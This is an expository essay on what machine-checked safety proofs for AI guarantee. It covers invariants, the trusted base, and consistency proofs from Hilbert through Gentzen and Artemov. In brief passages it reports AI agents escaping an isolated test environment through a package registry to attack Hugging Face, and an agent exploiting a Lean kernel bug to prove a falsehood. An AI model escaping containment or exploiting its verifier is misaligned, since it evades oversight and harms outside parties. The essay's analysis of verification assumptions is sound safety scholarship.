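# Conditional and partial guarantees from formal verification for advanced AI

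## What a machine-checked safety proof says and takes for granted

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer system meets a written description of what it must do or must never do. Engineers have used it on compilers, chips and operating systems. According to *What the Proofs Assume*, the proofs for seL4, the core of an operating system, reach down to its C code and, on some processors, to the binary code the machine runs. Some AI researchers now want such proofs for advanced AI. Their proposal, guaranteed safe AI, combines a mathematical description of the environment (a world model), a formal statement of what counts as safe, and a verifier that issues checkable proofs. The value of such a proof would depend heavily on its assumptions, as a very small program can show.

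A *theory* is a fixed set of axioms and rules that a computer can use to check proofs. It is *consistent* if it does not prove a contradiction. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, so its theorems carry no information. The *specification* is the formal statement of what the system must do or never do. People usually write large proofs in a *proof assistant*, a program such as Lean or Isabelle that helps them build the proof and then checks it. Only a small part of that program, the *kernel*, does the checking.

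The *trusted base* is everything that must be right for the guarantee to hold but that the proof does not establish. It includes the kernel and much else. According to *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, John Rushby introduced the idea in 1981 for computer security. *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025), which reports proofs about the software that operates hardware devices, describes the trusted base as the main threat to the validity of any verification result and adds that no proof about a real artifact is fully self-contained.

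### Safety as a claim about every run

In computer science, "safety" has a narrower meaning than in ordinary speech. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, introduced the term for properties that rule out some bad event while a program runs. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made this exact by treating a run as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences. A property is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite opening part that no continuation can repair. For example, "the agent never spends more than its limit" is a safety property, because once the agent has overspent, nothing that happens later can undo the violation. "Every valid request eventually gets an answer" is not a safety property, because at any given moment the answer may still be on its way. Alpern and Schneider call this second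 kind of property *liveness*.

The logical form of a safety claim explains why it is hard to establish. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, write Viol(P, x, s) for the claim that program P, after running on input x for s steps, has broken its specification. A computer can settle any single instance of this by running P for s steps and looking at the result. The claim that P is safe is then

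∀x ∀s ¬Viol(P, x, s)

or in words: for every input and every number of steps, there is no violation. Logicians call a statement of this shape a *Π1 statement*, meaning a claim that every case passes a check which a computer can perform. Its negation, that some input and some number of steps produce a violation, is a Σ1 statement. (The Greek letters come from an older notation in which "every" looked like a product and "some" like a sum.)

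A single failing run refutes a Π1 statement, and anyone who doubts the result can repeat the run. A passed test settles only its own case. Dijkstra (1970) gave the standard illustration in *Notes on Structured Programming*, using a machine at his university that had a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. There are 2^54 such multiplications, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of them in its working life, but nobody could know in advance which ones, so its users needed every one to be right.

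A safety proof has to cover every case, and a list of tests on a real computer never will, even though, as Kang and Kim accept, the computer is finite. A machine with n bits of memory has at most 2^n states, and checking every reachable state would be a proof, because the list is known to be complete. But a real machine has billions of bits, so no one can carry out that check.

A proof can cover every case without checking each one, usually by using an *invariant*, a property that holds in every initial state and that every step of the program preserves. The proof establishes both of these facts and also shows that no state with the property is a violation. Each of these three parts concerns one state or one step, so a person or a machine can establish it from the program's code alone. By mathematical induction, the property then holds after any number of steps, so the program never reaches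 a violation. Undecidability, the fact that no one procedure can sort all programs into safe and unsafe, does not rule out such a proof for a particular program.

### A payment controller

Suppose a company lets an AI agent make payments, up to 100 in all. A small controller stands between the agent and the bank and stores one number, *total*, which starts at 0. When the agent requests a payment *x* (a whole number, zero or more), the controller computes *total* + *x*. If the result is at most 100, the controller approves the payment and stores the result as the new *total*. Otherwise it refuses the payment and leaves *total* unchanged. The specification is that the approved payments never add up to more than 100.

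The invariant is total ≤ 100. It holds at the start, because total is 0. Suppose it holds before some request. If the controller approves the request, the new total is total + x, which the controller has already checked is at most 100. If it refuses, total does not change. So the invariant also holds after the request, and by induction it holds after any number of requests, of any size and in any order. Since total is the sum of the payments approved so far, the agent never spends more than 100.

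That proof is correct for ordinary integers. But suppose the company installs the controller on a chip that stores `total` in eight bits. Eight bits can hold the numbers 0 to 255, and a sum that passes 255 wraps round and continues from 0. If `total` is 90 and the agent requests 200, the true sum is 290, but the chip computes 290 − 256 = 34. Since 34 is at most 100, the controller approves the payment. The agent has now spent 290, and because `total` is 34, it can spend another 66.

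Testing could easily miss this. The counter wraps only when total + x reaches 256. Since total is never above 100, a tester who tried a million payments of up to 155 each would see only correct decisions.

The inequality total ≤ 100 is still true on the chip, where the stored number is 34. Someone who had written the specification as "total never exceeds 100" could prove it again for 8-bit arithmetic. The theorem would be valid even though the controller has paid out 290, because the stored total no longer matches the amount paid.

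When people objected that Dijkstra's correctness proofs assumed perfect arithmetic, he answered that a programmer should state at the outset which properties of the machine's operations the proof relies on. His own example, a program that computes the remainder when a is divided by d, required exact integer arithmetic between 0 and 2a. The company can do the same for the payment controller by stating the assumption that no request exceeds 155. If that holds, total + x never exceeds 255, the counter never wraps, and the original proof holds on the chip. Alternatively, the company can change the test to x ≤ 100 − total. The subtraction cannot go below zero, since total is at most 100, and a request for 200 now fails when the remaining allowance is 10.

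Something similar happened with binary search, which finds an entry in a sorted list by repeatedly checking the middle and discarding half. Jon Bentley published a version in a well-known textbook in 1986, with a proof of correctness and tests. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, reported that it contained a bug that had gone unnoticed for two decades, and that Bloch's own version in the standard Java library had the same bug. The program computes the midpoint as (low + high) / 2, and for lists of about a billion entries or more, the sum can exceed the largest integer the machine can store and turn negative. Writing low + (high − low) / 2 instead avoids the problem. Bloch concluded that a proof is not enough without testing. That's fair, but a test would have caught the bug only if someone had tried a list of about a billion entries, which was inconceivable in the 1980s.

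### What the proof depends on

Kang and Kim name four conditions that must hold for an accepted safety proof to mean that the deployed system is safe, and the proof establishes none of them. The checker must be sound, the theory must be consistent, the definitions must be adequate, and the model must fit the deployed system.

A *sound checker* accepts only real proofs in its theory. Without one, the file that supposedly proves the controller safe might contain no proof at all. A checker's soundness is itself a Π1 statement about a program, because it means that no input makes the checker accept a false proof. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, describes two ways to reduce the risk of accepting one. Under the de Bruijn criterion, the proof assistant stores the whole low-level proof, so a sceptic can check it with a separate small program, perhaps one they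 wrote themselves. Under the LCF architecture, the system keeps only the theorems, and the programming language guarantees that only the kernel's rules can create them. This saves a lot of memory, but the sceptic has to trust the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends its strictest check for any proof that may be malicious, including unreviewed AI-generated proofs. That check can run the proof through several independently written kernels. Experience supports this precaution, since Lean's developers repaired kernel bugs in 2026, including one that an OpenAI agent had used to derive a falsehood.

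*Touring the MetaCoq Project* (2021), which describes an effort to verify the proof assistant Coq, distinguishes a trusted theory base, the logic, from a trusted code base, the program that implements it. Either can be flawed when the other is not, so a checker with no bugs can still implement an inconsistent logic.

If a consistent theory with basic arithmetic proves a Π1 statement, the statement is true. Suppose the theory proves that the controller never overspends, but in the model some list of requests does make it overspend. The list is finite, so basic arithmetic is enough to check it line by line and prove that the controller overspends. The theory would then prove both a statement and its negation, so it would be inconsistent. By Gödel's second theorem, no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency, so this assumption has to come from outside the theory.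 But every proof in the theory relies on the same assumption, and Kang and Kim point out that logicians have studied it for a century, whereas the safety of each new program is a new claim.

Lean can establish that a statement has a proof but, according to its manual, not whether the statement is the intended one. "Total never exceeds 100" and "the agent never spends more than 100" are equivalent in ordinary arithmetic but not on the chip, and no kernel would reject either statement. A theorem can also be empty. If it begins with a condition that nothing satisfies, such as a payment both above and below 50, it holds for every controller, including one that approves everything. *SoK* (2026), a survey of verification tools for a family of cryptographic systems, counts the theorem statement as part of the trusted base for this reason. Paulson considers the danger smaller in pure mathematics,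 where most of the definitions already exist, than in work on real-world problems. He complains in particular about security proofs in which somebody has formalised the model in a dubious way to favour the desired result.

Finally, the proof assumes that the model matches the deployed system. The 8-bit chip violated this assumption and could do so again after the repair. If the agent requests 300 and the chip keeps only the last eight bits, the controller reads 44 and approves the request, but the bank pays 300.

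Kang and Kim give a larger example. In July 2026, agents built on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They escaped through the package registry, the one component with limited internet access. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment beforehand. According to Kang and Kim, those tests covered a model of the environment in which the registry only fetched packages, but the agents could also make the real registry send requests from its server. A safety proof for that model of the environment would have been valid but would not have prevented the escape.

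The soundness of the checker and the consistency of the theory are mathematical claims, which further mathematics can at least support. People have to judge whether the definitions are adequate by reading them, and whether the model is adequate by comparing it with the world. Kang and Kim add that many proofs can share a checker, a theory and a set of definitions, but every deployment tests the model again, often with an adversary looking for places where it doesn't match the world. The developers of seL4 rank the risks similarly. They assume that their logic is consistent and that their proof assistant checked the proof correctly, but they tell worried readers to look at the assumptions about the machine, which are "much more likely to cause problems".

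### Conditional and partial guarantees

Those assumptions about the machine make the proof a *conditional guarantee*, meaning a proof that a property holds provided that listed assumptions hold. The seL4 proof assumes that about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code (for one family of processors) are correct, that the hardware behaves as the formal model predicts, and that no device with direct access to memory overwrites the system's core. If one of these assumptions is false, the theorem remains true but does not apply to the actual machine. The guarantee "The agent never spends more than 100, provided that no request exceeds 155" has the same form.

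A *partial guarantee* is a proof that covers only some properties, inputs or components of a system. seL4's confidentiality proof covers leaks through the storage inside the system's core but not timing leaks, in which an attacker infers a secret from how long an operation takes. The payment proof is also partial. It doesn't cover who receives the money or whether legitimate payments go through, so a controller that refused every request would satisfy the specification.

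Most real guarantees are both conditional and partial. If a condition fails, the promised property may fail too, whereas a partial guarantee can hold while harm occurs in a way it doesn't cover. The seL4 proofs also leave out about 1,200 lines of start-up code. This omission is a condition rather than a case of partial coverage, because the proof assumes that the system begins in a consistent state. An invariant that fails at the start gives no protection later, so an error in the start-up code could undo the guarantee for everything after it. Whenever the verified part of a system relies on an unverified part, the omission should be listed as an assumption.

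In the 1920s, David Hilbert wanted a guarantee for mathematics like the one a safety proof offers for a program. As Zach (2026) describes the plan in *Hilbert's Program and Infinity*, mathematicians would first write mathematics as derivations in a formal theory and then prove, by finite means alone, the Π1 statement that no derivation ends in a contradiction. Most logicians think Gödel showed that this goal can't be reached. But in later work, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program* traces from Gerhard Gentzen in the 1930s, logicians proved consistency by stating the extra assumption each proof needs and measuring how strong it is.

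## Consistency proofs after Gödel

In 1900 Hilbert asked for a proof that the axioms for the real numbers never lead to a contradiction, and in 1921 he proposed a way to find such a proof. By then set theory had produced paradoxes, and critics such as L. E. J. Brouwer and Hermann Weyl objected to reasoning about infinite collections as if they were complete. Hilbert wanted to keep that reasoning and prove it harmless by methods its critics already accepted. He called these methods *finitary*.

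Finitary reasoning deals with concrete signs, such as rows of strokes, that a person can write down, join and compare. A formal derivation is a finite row of signs even when it is about infinite sets, so finitary reasoning can apply to the derivation but not to the sets. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hilbert accepted a general statement like 1 + n = n + 1 only as a claim that asserts something once a particular n is given. The statement that a theory is consistent has the same form, because it means that no given sequence of formulas is a derivation of a contradiction.

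Hilbert never fixed the limits of finitary reasoning. The usual formal version is *primitive recursive arithmetic* (PRA). Its functions are those that a computer can calculate using only loops whose number of repetitions is set before they start, and it allows induction only for properties that a computer can check for any particular number. *Peano arithmetic* (PA), the standard theory of the whole numbers, allows induction for every property that its language can express, including those of the form "for every x there is a y such that for every z ...", which no computer can check in general. A finitary proof that PA is consistent would have been a first success for Hilbert's program.

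### Why consistency was enough

Weyl complained that Hilbert was securing the consistency of mathematics and not its truth. A consistent theory can indeed prove false statements, but if it contains basic arithmetic, it cannot prove a false Π1 statement. In *Provability of Consistency*, a message to the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list, Freund (2019) takes this guarantee to be the real point of Hilbert's program.

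This is the same argument as for the payment controller. Suppose a theory T proves ∀x F(x), where a computer can check F for any particular number, but F fails for some number k. T can reproduce the failed check line by line, so it proves ¬F(k). It also proves F(k), which follows from ∀x F(x), so T is inconsistent.

A safety theorem, like Fermat's Last Theorem, is a Π1 statement, so its proof may use any axioms that are consistent with one another, whether or not they are true. An engineer who regards infinite sets as a fiction can still rely on a safety proof that uses set theory, if set theory is consistent. If the program, as modelled, ever broke its rule, the record of the failing run, together with the safety proof, would yield a contradiction in set theory.

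Liveness claims do not get this protection. If "every valid request eventually gets an answer" is false, some request waits forever, but there may be no finite calculation that shows this, and so no failed check for T to reproduce.

### Gödel's second theorem

For most of the 1920s the program seemed to be going well. Wilhelm Ackermann published a consistency proof in 1924 that contained an error, and John von Neumann then gave a correct one for a system without induction. In 1928 Hilbert told the International Congress of Mathematicians that Ackermann and von Neumann had proved the consistency of number theory. Gödel announced his first incompleteness theorem two years later at a meeting in Königsberg. Von Neumann was there and soon wrote to him with a corollary, which Gödel had already found.

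That corollary is the second incompleteness theorem, which *An Incompleteness Theorem via Ordinal Analysis* (Walsh, 2021) states as follows: no consistent and recursively axiomatizable extension of elementary arithmetic proves its own consistency. "Recursively axiomatizable" means that a program can list the axioms. Elementary arithmetic is even weaker than PRA, so the theorem covers almost every theory that mathematicians use. The theorem requires consistency because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency.

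The theorem also assumes the usual way of expressing consistency. Gödel gave every derivation a code number, so that "x is the code of a derivation of 0 = 1 in T" became a statement of arithmetic. Con(T) is the Π1 statement that no x has this property. Logicians have found other formulas for consistency that T can prove. One, which goes back to J. Barkley Rosser, counts a derivation as a proof only if no shorter derivation refutes its conclusion, but few people accept that as a definition of proof.

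The reasoning behind the theorem is short once the coding is in place. Gödel constructed a sentence G that is equivalent, in T, to "T does not prove G". If T proved G, then T could check that proof and conclude that T proves G, which is equivalent to the negation of G. T would then be inconsistent. So if T is consistent, it does not prove G. T can carry out this whole argument itself, and so it proves "if Con(T), then G". If T also proved Con(T), it would prove G, and a consistent T does not. (Löb's theorem later extended the result from consistency to other claims that whatever a theory proves is true.)

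If PA can reproduce every finitary argument, then a finitary proof that PA is consistent would give a proof of Con(PA) within PA, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. In 1931 Gödel left open whether some finitary methods might not be formalizable in theories like PA. Since about 1934 almost everyone has accepted that PA can reproduce all the methods that Hilbert's school had counted as finitary.

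The theorem also gives an example of a consistent theory that proves a false liveness claim. Suppose a program searches through every derivation in PA and halts if it finds a contradiction. If PA is consistent, the program never halts, and PA does not prove Con(PA). Adding the negation of Con(PA) to PA as an axiom therefore cannot create a contradiction, but the enlarged theory proves that the program will eventually halt.

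### The regress

Somebody who wants a proof of Con(PA) can add it to PA as an axiom. The new theory, PA + Con(PA), proves PA consistent in one line, but by Gödel's theorem it does not prove its own consistency. Adding the new theory's consistency statement as a further axiom gives a third theory, which does not prove its own consistency either. The same is true of the theory that combines all the finite stages of this process.

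Set theory gives a more natural proof. The axioms of PA are true of the natural numbers and the rules of logic preserve truth, so PA never proves a contradiction. Chow (2018), in *The Consistency of Arithmetic*, points out that this settles the question by the ordinary standards of mathematics. But the proof assumes that every formula of arithmetic, however many quantifiers it contains, expresses a definite property of the numbers, and a sceptic about PA may doubt this. A sceptic can also ask for a consistency proof of set theory, which would need still stronger assumptions.

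Some very good mathematicians have doubted that PA is consistent. In a 2010 lecture, Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields medallist, said he seriously suspected that someone might find a contradiction in PA. About a year later, Edward Nelson of Princeton announced that he had found one, even in a small part of PRA. Daniel Tausk and Terence Tao each found a fatal error. Nelson withdrew the claim but still called the consistency of PA an open problem.

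Chow answers that the regress does not depend on Gödel. Every proof assumes something, and anyone can doubt the assumption and ask for a proof of it, so people eventually have to accept something without proof. The useful question is which assumptions a given consistency proof needs, and whether they are easier to accept than the theory itself.

### Relative consistency

A *relative consistency* proof shows that one theory is consistent if another is. The usual method is *interpretation*, which translates the language of the first theory into that of the second. Hilbert had used it in the 1890s to show that geometry is consistent if analysis (the theory of the real numbers) is consistent.

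In the translation, "point" becomes a pair of real numbers (a, b). "Line" becomes an equation ux + vy = w, with u and v not both zero, and two equations count as the same line if one is a multiple of the other. "The point lies on the line" becomes "the pair satisfies the equation". Each axiom of geometry becomes a statement about real numbers that must be proved in analysis.

Take the axiom that exactly one line passes through two different points. For the points (a, b) and (c, d), the equation

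(d − b)(x − a) = (c − a)(y − b)

holds at both of them, and some algebra shows that any other equation of this kind that holds at both is a multiple of it. Euclid's parallel axiom is no harder. If (a, b) does not lie on the line ux + vy = w, then ux + vy = ua + vb passes through (a, b) and never meets the first line, since the same left-hand side cannot have two different values. Any other line through (a, b) has a different slope and does meet it.

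Once we have proved the translation of every axiom of geometry in analysis, we can translate any derivation in geometry line by line into a derivation in analysis, because both theories use the same rules of logic. A contradiction derived in geometry would then give a contradiction in analysis, so geometry is consistent if analysis is.

The translation is a mechanical procedure on finite strings of symbols, so this conditional has a finitary proof, which Gödel's theorem does not rule out. The proof gives no reason to believe that analysis is consistent, but anyone who already relies on analysis can use geometry without further risk of contradiction.

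Some reductions are impossible. For example, PA cannot prove that PA + Con(PA) is consistent if PA is. If it could, the stronger theory would prove its own consistency, because it has Con(PA) as an axiom, contradicting Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Adding Con(PA) therefore increases consistency strength.

### Gentzen's proof

In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved PA consistent by assuming one principle that PA cannot prove. He simplified derivations through a series of *reduction steps*, which can make a derivation longer. For example, if a derivation uses induction to reach a conclusion about the number 1,000, a reduction step can replace the induction with 1,000 separate inferences, each from one number to the next. To show that the process must end, Gentzen needed a measure on which one induction outweighs any finite number of ordinary inferences.

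*Ordinals* provide such a measure. Imagine a game with two counters, a and b. On each move the player either lowers b by one, or lowers a by one and resets b to any whole number, however large, so nobody can say in advance how long the game will last. But it must end, because a can fall only finitely many times, and b can fall only finitely many times before a has to fall again. The ordinal for this position is ω·a + b, where ω is larger than every finite number. Larger ordinals, such as ω², ω^ω and ω^(ω^ω), describe games with more elaborate resets. The first ordinal above all such towers of exponents is ε0.

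Chow shows that each ordinal below ε0 can be treated as a finite list whose entries are smaller lists of the same kind, even though these ordinals sound more infinite than the numbers whose theory they are supposed to justify. In bracket notation, () is 0, (()) is 1 and ((())) is ω. A simple rule, much like alphabetical order, determines which of two lists is larger.

*Goodstein revisited* (2014) summarises how Gentzen used ordinals in his consistency proof for Peano arithmetic (PA). He assigned every derivation in PA an ordinal below ε0 so that each reduction step produces a derivation with a smaller ordinal. If PA had a derivation of a contradiction, it could always be reduced to another such derivation, and the ordinals of these derivations would form an endless descending sequence. If no such sequence exists, PA is consistent.

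So the added assumption is that no primitive recursive sequence of ordinals below ε0 descends forever. An equivalent assumption is *transfinite induction up to ε0*, which says that if a property holds of an ordinal whenever it holds of all smaller ones, then it holds of every ordinal below ε0. According to *Some reflections on the relationship between logical incompleteness and concrete incompleteness* (2024), Gentzen applied this induction only to primitive recursive properties, and the rest of the proof is finitary. PA proves such induction up to each particular ordinal below ε0, so the assumption goes only just beyond what PA can prove.

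The proof does not assume that infinite sets exist, and it avoids the strongest part of PA, induction for properties with any number of quantifiers. Chow describes Gentzen's theory, PRA with the new principle, as neither weaker nor stronger than PA, because it proves Con(PA), which PA does not, but does not prove all of PA's induction axioms. By another standard it is stronger, because it can interpret PA, in the way that analysis interprets geometry, and PA cannot interpret it.

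Many mathematicians were unimpressed by Gentzen's consistency proof. *Five Conferences on Undecidability* (2007) repeats a French mathematician's joke that Gentzen proved induction up to ω using induction up to ε0. It credits Georg Kreisel with the reply that PA applies induction up to ω to arbitrary statements, whereas Gentzen applied the longer induction only to statements without quantifiers. *From Boolean Valued Analysis to Quantum Set Theory* (2021) quotes Bourbaki, the French group of mathematicians, as writing that the certainty of such reasoning is "essentially a matter of personal psychology for each mathematician".

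The proof probably does little to persuade a sceptic. Voevodsky knew the standard proofs and did not find them convincing. Few people who doubt that PA is consistent will feel sure that every descent from ε0 ends. But Gentzen replaced a general worry about PA with one exact assumption, which anyone can examine separately, and he showed that no smaller ordinal would suffice. Logicians have since assigned ordinals to many stronger theories and used them to compare the theories' strength. Walsh used such ordinals to prove that a sequence of sound theories above a certain minimum strength must end if each theory proves the next one sound. (Soundness here is a stronger property than consistency.) A sceptic can always ask for a stronger theory to justify the first one in the sequence.

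### Artemov's scheme

The logician Sergei Artemov argues that PA can prove its own consistency after all, because Con(PA) is the wrong formula. PA has *nonstandard models*, structures that satisfy all its axioms but contain extra elements larger than every ordinary number. In these structures, "for every x" includes the extra elements. Con(PA) is false in some of them, but only because an extra element satisfies the definition of a code of a derivation of 0 = 1, even though no extra element is the code of a real, finite derivation. In *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency*, Artemov (2025) therefore replaces the formula with a scheme, an infinite list that contains the statement "n is not the code of a derivation of 0 = 1" for each ordinary number n.

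Artemov requires a proof of a scheme to be a *selector proof*, which consists of a program that constructs a PA proof of the nth statement for any n, and a single PA proof that the program always succeeds. *Provability of Consistency* (Artemov, 2026) describes one. Given a derivation in PA, the program finds an upper limit on the complexity of the formulas in it. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can define truth for all of arithmetic, but for each level of complexity some formula defines truth up to that level. Under the definition for the level the program found, every axiom in the derivation is true and every rule preserves truth. Truth is therefore an invariant of the derivation, just as total ≤ 100 was an invariant of the payment controller. Since 0 = 1 is not true, the derivation does not end with it.

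In 2019, members of the Foundations of Mathematics list debated an earlier version of this work. Chow (2019), in *Forward*, replied that logicians had long known of consistency proofs for arbitrarily large fragments of PA and saw no new philosophical insight in them. Heck (2019) agreed, and added that Hilbert would then need a proof that the system of schematic reasoning was itself consistent. Artemov has since answered part of this by showing that selector proofs add no new theorems to PA.

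Till Mossakowski objected that proving infinitely many statements at once requires a stronger system than PA. In the same discussion, Popescu (2019) thought PA was strong enough, but agreed that "PA proves every case of the scheme" is a statement about PA, so justifying it rigorously requires an underlying logic for reasoning about PA.

Freund asked what anyone would gain from consistency in Artemov's sense. Ordinary consistency guarantees that the Π1 theorems of PA are true. Freund argued that Artemov's scheme does not support the same deduction inside PA, because a counterexample to such a theorem might be a nonstandard number. Artemov (2019) answered that trust in consistency could now increase, since a small part of PA was enough to prove the consistency of the whole. In a later message, Artemov accepted that Con(PA) has no finitary proof but maintained that the scheme is an equally legitimate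 way to express what Hilbert meant.

An older theorem makes Freund's question harder to answer. *Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby, 2025), which credits the result to the logician A. Ignjatović, shows that PA has a selector proof of the consistency of a theory W exactly when PA proves the relative consistency statement "if PA is consistent, then W is consistent". When W is PA itself, this becomes the trivial statement "if PA is consistent, then PA is consistent". It also follows that PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA + Con(PA). The paper takes no side in the philosophical dispute.

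A very simple selector shows how little the formal result requires. Given a number n, the program checks whether n is the code of a derivation of 0 = 1. If it isn't, the program writes out the check as a proof that n is not such a code. If it is, PA is inconsistent and proves everything, so the program derives the same statement, now false, from the contradiction. PA can verify that this program never fails, and the same method would work for an inconsistent theory.

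Artemov discusses this program and rejects it as gerrymandered. On Artemov's view, a selector counts only if it comes from a genuine informal proof of consistency. The traditional reading of Gödel's theorem also needs an informal judgement, because nothing else favours Con(PA) over Rosser's formula. That reply is fair, but it makes the argument depend on the informal proof. Artemov acknowledges that this proof needs induction for formulas of unlimited complexity, which is what a sceptic about PA doubts. The small part of PA that Artemov mentioned verifies only that the program produces PA proofs, and a sceptic has no more reason to trust those than any other PA proofs. Artemov (2026) concludes that the result removes a perceived logical barrier to self-verifying theorem provers and AI. The result does let such a system construct these proofs about itself, but it gives nobody a new reason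 to believe them.

### Willard's self-justifying theories

Dan Willard kept the usual idea of consistency and weakened the theory. We can easily add an axiom to a theory that amounts to "no derivation from these axioms, including this one, ends in 0 = 1", and the theory then proves its own consistency in one line. But if the theory is strong enough for Gödel's argument, the new axiom makes it inconsistent. *About the Chasm Separating the Goals of Hilbert's Consistency Program* (Willard, 2018) reviews 25 years of work on theories weak enough to remain consistent when the axiom is added.

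PA proves that every number has a successor and that any two numbers have a sum and a product. Willard's theories can express "x + y = z" and "x · y = z" through subtraction and division, but they do not always prove that such a z exists. Which of these facts a theory can prove alongside its own consistency depends on its rules of proof. Ordinary systems include *modus ponens*, which infers B from A and "if A, then B". Pavel Pudlák, Robert Solovay and others showed that no natural theory of this kind with such rules can prove its own consistency if it proves that every number has a successor. Under semantic tableaux, a more restrictive method without modus ponens, a theory can prove its own consistency and also prove that successors and sums always exist, but not that products do.

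Willard's theories still prove counterparts of all the Π1 theorems of PA, in a slightly different language. They lack short proofs that enormous numbers such as 2^(2^100) exist, but Willard argues that practical problems such as global warming do not require such proofs.

Willard's theories are exceptions that help to show where Gödel's theorem stops applying, but they do not end the regress. As Chow remarks, a theory's proof of its own consistency will hardly reassure people who doubt that the theory is consistent, since an inconsistent theory would prove its own consistency too. The reason to believe that Willard's theories are consistent is a proof in ordinary arithmetic, which is stronger than they are.

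## Measuring which axioms a theorem needs

Gentzen measured the assumption needed to prove a whole theory consistent. Logicians have also studied which axioms individual theorems need and how much of mathematics a weak theory can support. This work recovers part of what Hilbert wanted, because a theorem that follows from weak axioms stays secure even if someone finds a contradiction in stronger ones. Solomon Feferman and Stephen Simpson both spoke about such results at a symposium on Hilbert's program and published their papers in 1988.

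### Feferman's relativized program

In *Hilbert's program relativized; Proof-theoretical and foundational reductions*, Feferman (1988) surveyed results that grew out of Hilbert's program and organised them around a wider set of aims than Hilbert's own. A relativized program starts with a theory that somebody doubts and another that they accept. It looks for a mechanical method that turns proofs in the doubted theory into proofs in the accepted one, and for an elementary proof that the method works. The method may cover only one kind of statement, such as Π1 statements.

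Gödel gave an early example in 1933. Brouwer's followers reject the law of excluded middle, the principle that every statement is either true or false, so they reject many proofs in PA. Gödel translated the formulas of PA so that "A or B" became "A and B are not both false". Under this translation, excluded middle becomes "A and not-A are not both false", which Brouwer's followers accept. A contradiction in PA would therefore give a contradiction in their own arithmetic. Their arithmetic is not finitary, but the result still answers a doubt they had about PA.

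The value of such a reduction depends on whether the accepted theory deserves more trust than the doubted one. *Relative consistency and accessible domains* calls this work a far-reaching generalization of Hilbert's program and leaves philosophers to explain what makes the constructive theories more elementary and more evident. *Relating Theories* defends Feferman and Wilfried Sieg's view that such reductions explain more than other ways of comparing theories.

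### Proving axioms from theorems

Logicians use *reverse mathematics*, which Harvey Friedman introduced in a 1974 lecture, to find out which axioms a theorem needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reverse Mathematics* (2024) explains the method with an example from geometry. Pythagoras's theorem follows from Euclid's parallel axiom, but one can also derive the parallel axiom from Pythagoras's theorem and the other axioms of geometry. Logicians call this second proof a *reversal*. It shows that the parallel axiom is necessary, since any assumption that yields Pythagoras's theorem, given the other axioms, also yields the parallel axiom.

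The other axioms serve as the *base theory*. It has to be strong enough to carry out both proofs but too weak to prove the parallel axiom by itself. If it could prove that axiom, it would prove both statements, and their equivalence would be trivial.

Friedman's base theory is about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. A set can code a real number by listing fractions that approach it at a fixed rate, and similar codes represent continuous functions and countable groups. These codes cover most of analysis and a good deal of algebra, but not theorems about arbitrary uncountable collections.

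In RCA0, the modern version of the base theory, a set exists if a computer can decide which numbers belong to it, perhaps by consulting other sets. RCA0 allows induction for properties of the form "some number passes this check", which is more than PRA allows but much less than PA allows. Four stronger theories add axioms under which more sets exist.

| Theory | Sets that it provides | A theorem of this strength |
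|---|---|---|
| RCA0 | Sets that a computer can decide | A continuous function that goes from negative to positive is zero somewhere |
| WKL0 | An infinite path through every infinite tree of 0s and 1s | Heine–Borel: if a sequence of open intervals covers the numbers from 0 to 1, finitely many of them already do |
| ACA0 | Every set that a formula can define by quantifying over numbers | Bolzano–Weierstrass: every bounded sequence of real numbers has a convergent subsequence |
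| ATR0 | Sets that result from repeating such definitions along a countable well-ordering | Of any two countable well-orderings, one matches an opening part of the other |
| Π¹₁-CA0 | Every set that a formula can define with "for every set of numbers" in front of an ACA0 definition | Any countable abelian group splits into two parts, one divisible and the other reduced |

RCA0 proves the theorem in its own row. Each of the other theorems is equivalent, over RCA0, to the axiom that defines its theory. (A well-ordering is an order in which nothing descends forever, like the ordinals that Gentzen used.)

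WKL0 takes its name from weak König's lemma, which says that every infinite tree has a path. A tree here is a set of finite strings of 0s and 1s that contains every opening part of each of its strings. A path is an infinite string whose opening parts all belong to the tree. We can build a path by repeatedly choosing a branch with infinitely many strings beyond it, but a computer cannot in general tell which branch that is. Stephen Kleene constructed an infinite tree that has no computable path, even though a computer can decide which strings belong to the tree. So RCA0, whose axioms hold even if only computable sets exist, does not prove weak König's lemma.

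Simpson and his students classified hundreds of theorems in this way, and surprisingly, most belong to one of the five theories. There are exceptions, such as Ramsey's theorem for pairs. The theorem guarantees that if someone colours every pair of whole numbers red or blue, there is an infinite set of numbers whose pairs all have the same colour. WKL0 does not prove this theorem, and over RCA0 the theorem implies neither weak König's lemma nor the axiom of ACA0.

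### A reversal in outline

The usual proof of the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem works in ACA0. Given a sequence of numbers between 0 and 1, the proof repeatedly halves the interval, each time keeping a half that contains infinitely many terms. At least one half always does. The chosen intervals shrink to a point, and taking a term from each, always later in the sequence than the one before, gives a subsequence that converges to that point. A computer can't always choose the correct halves. But a half contains infinitely many terms exactly when, for every m, some term after the mth lies in it. This formula quantifies only over numbers, so ACA0 provides a set that records the correct choices.

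The reversal starts from RCA0, assumes the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem, and derives the axiom of ACA0. We number all computer programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and run them in parallel, gradually giving each one more steps. We keep a running total that starts at 0, and add 2^−k when program k halts. The total never falls and never exceeds 1, so by the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem, some subsequence of these totals converges to a number c. Since the totals never fall, the whole sequence converges to c.

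Anyone who knew c could work out which programs halt. For program 5, they would wait until the running total is less than 1/32 below c. If program 5 has not halted by then, it never will, because halting would add 1/32 and take the total above c. The same method works for every program, so the set of programs that halt is computable from c, and RCA0 can therefore prove that the set exists, given c.

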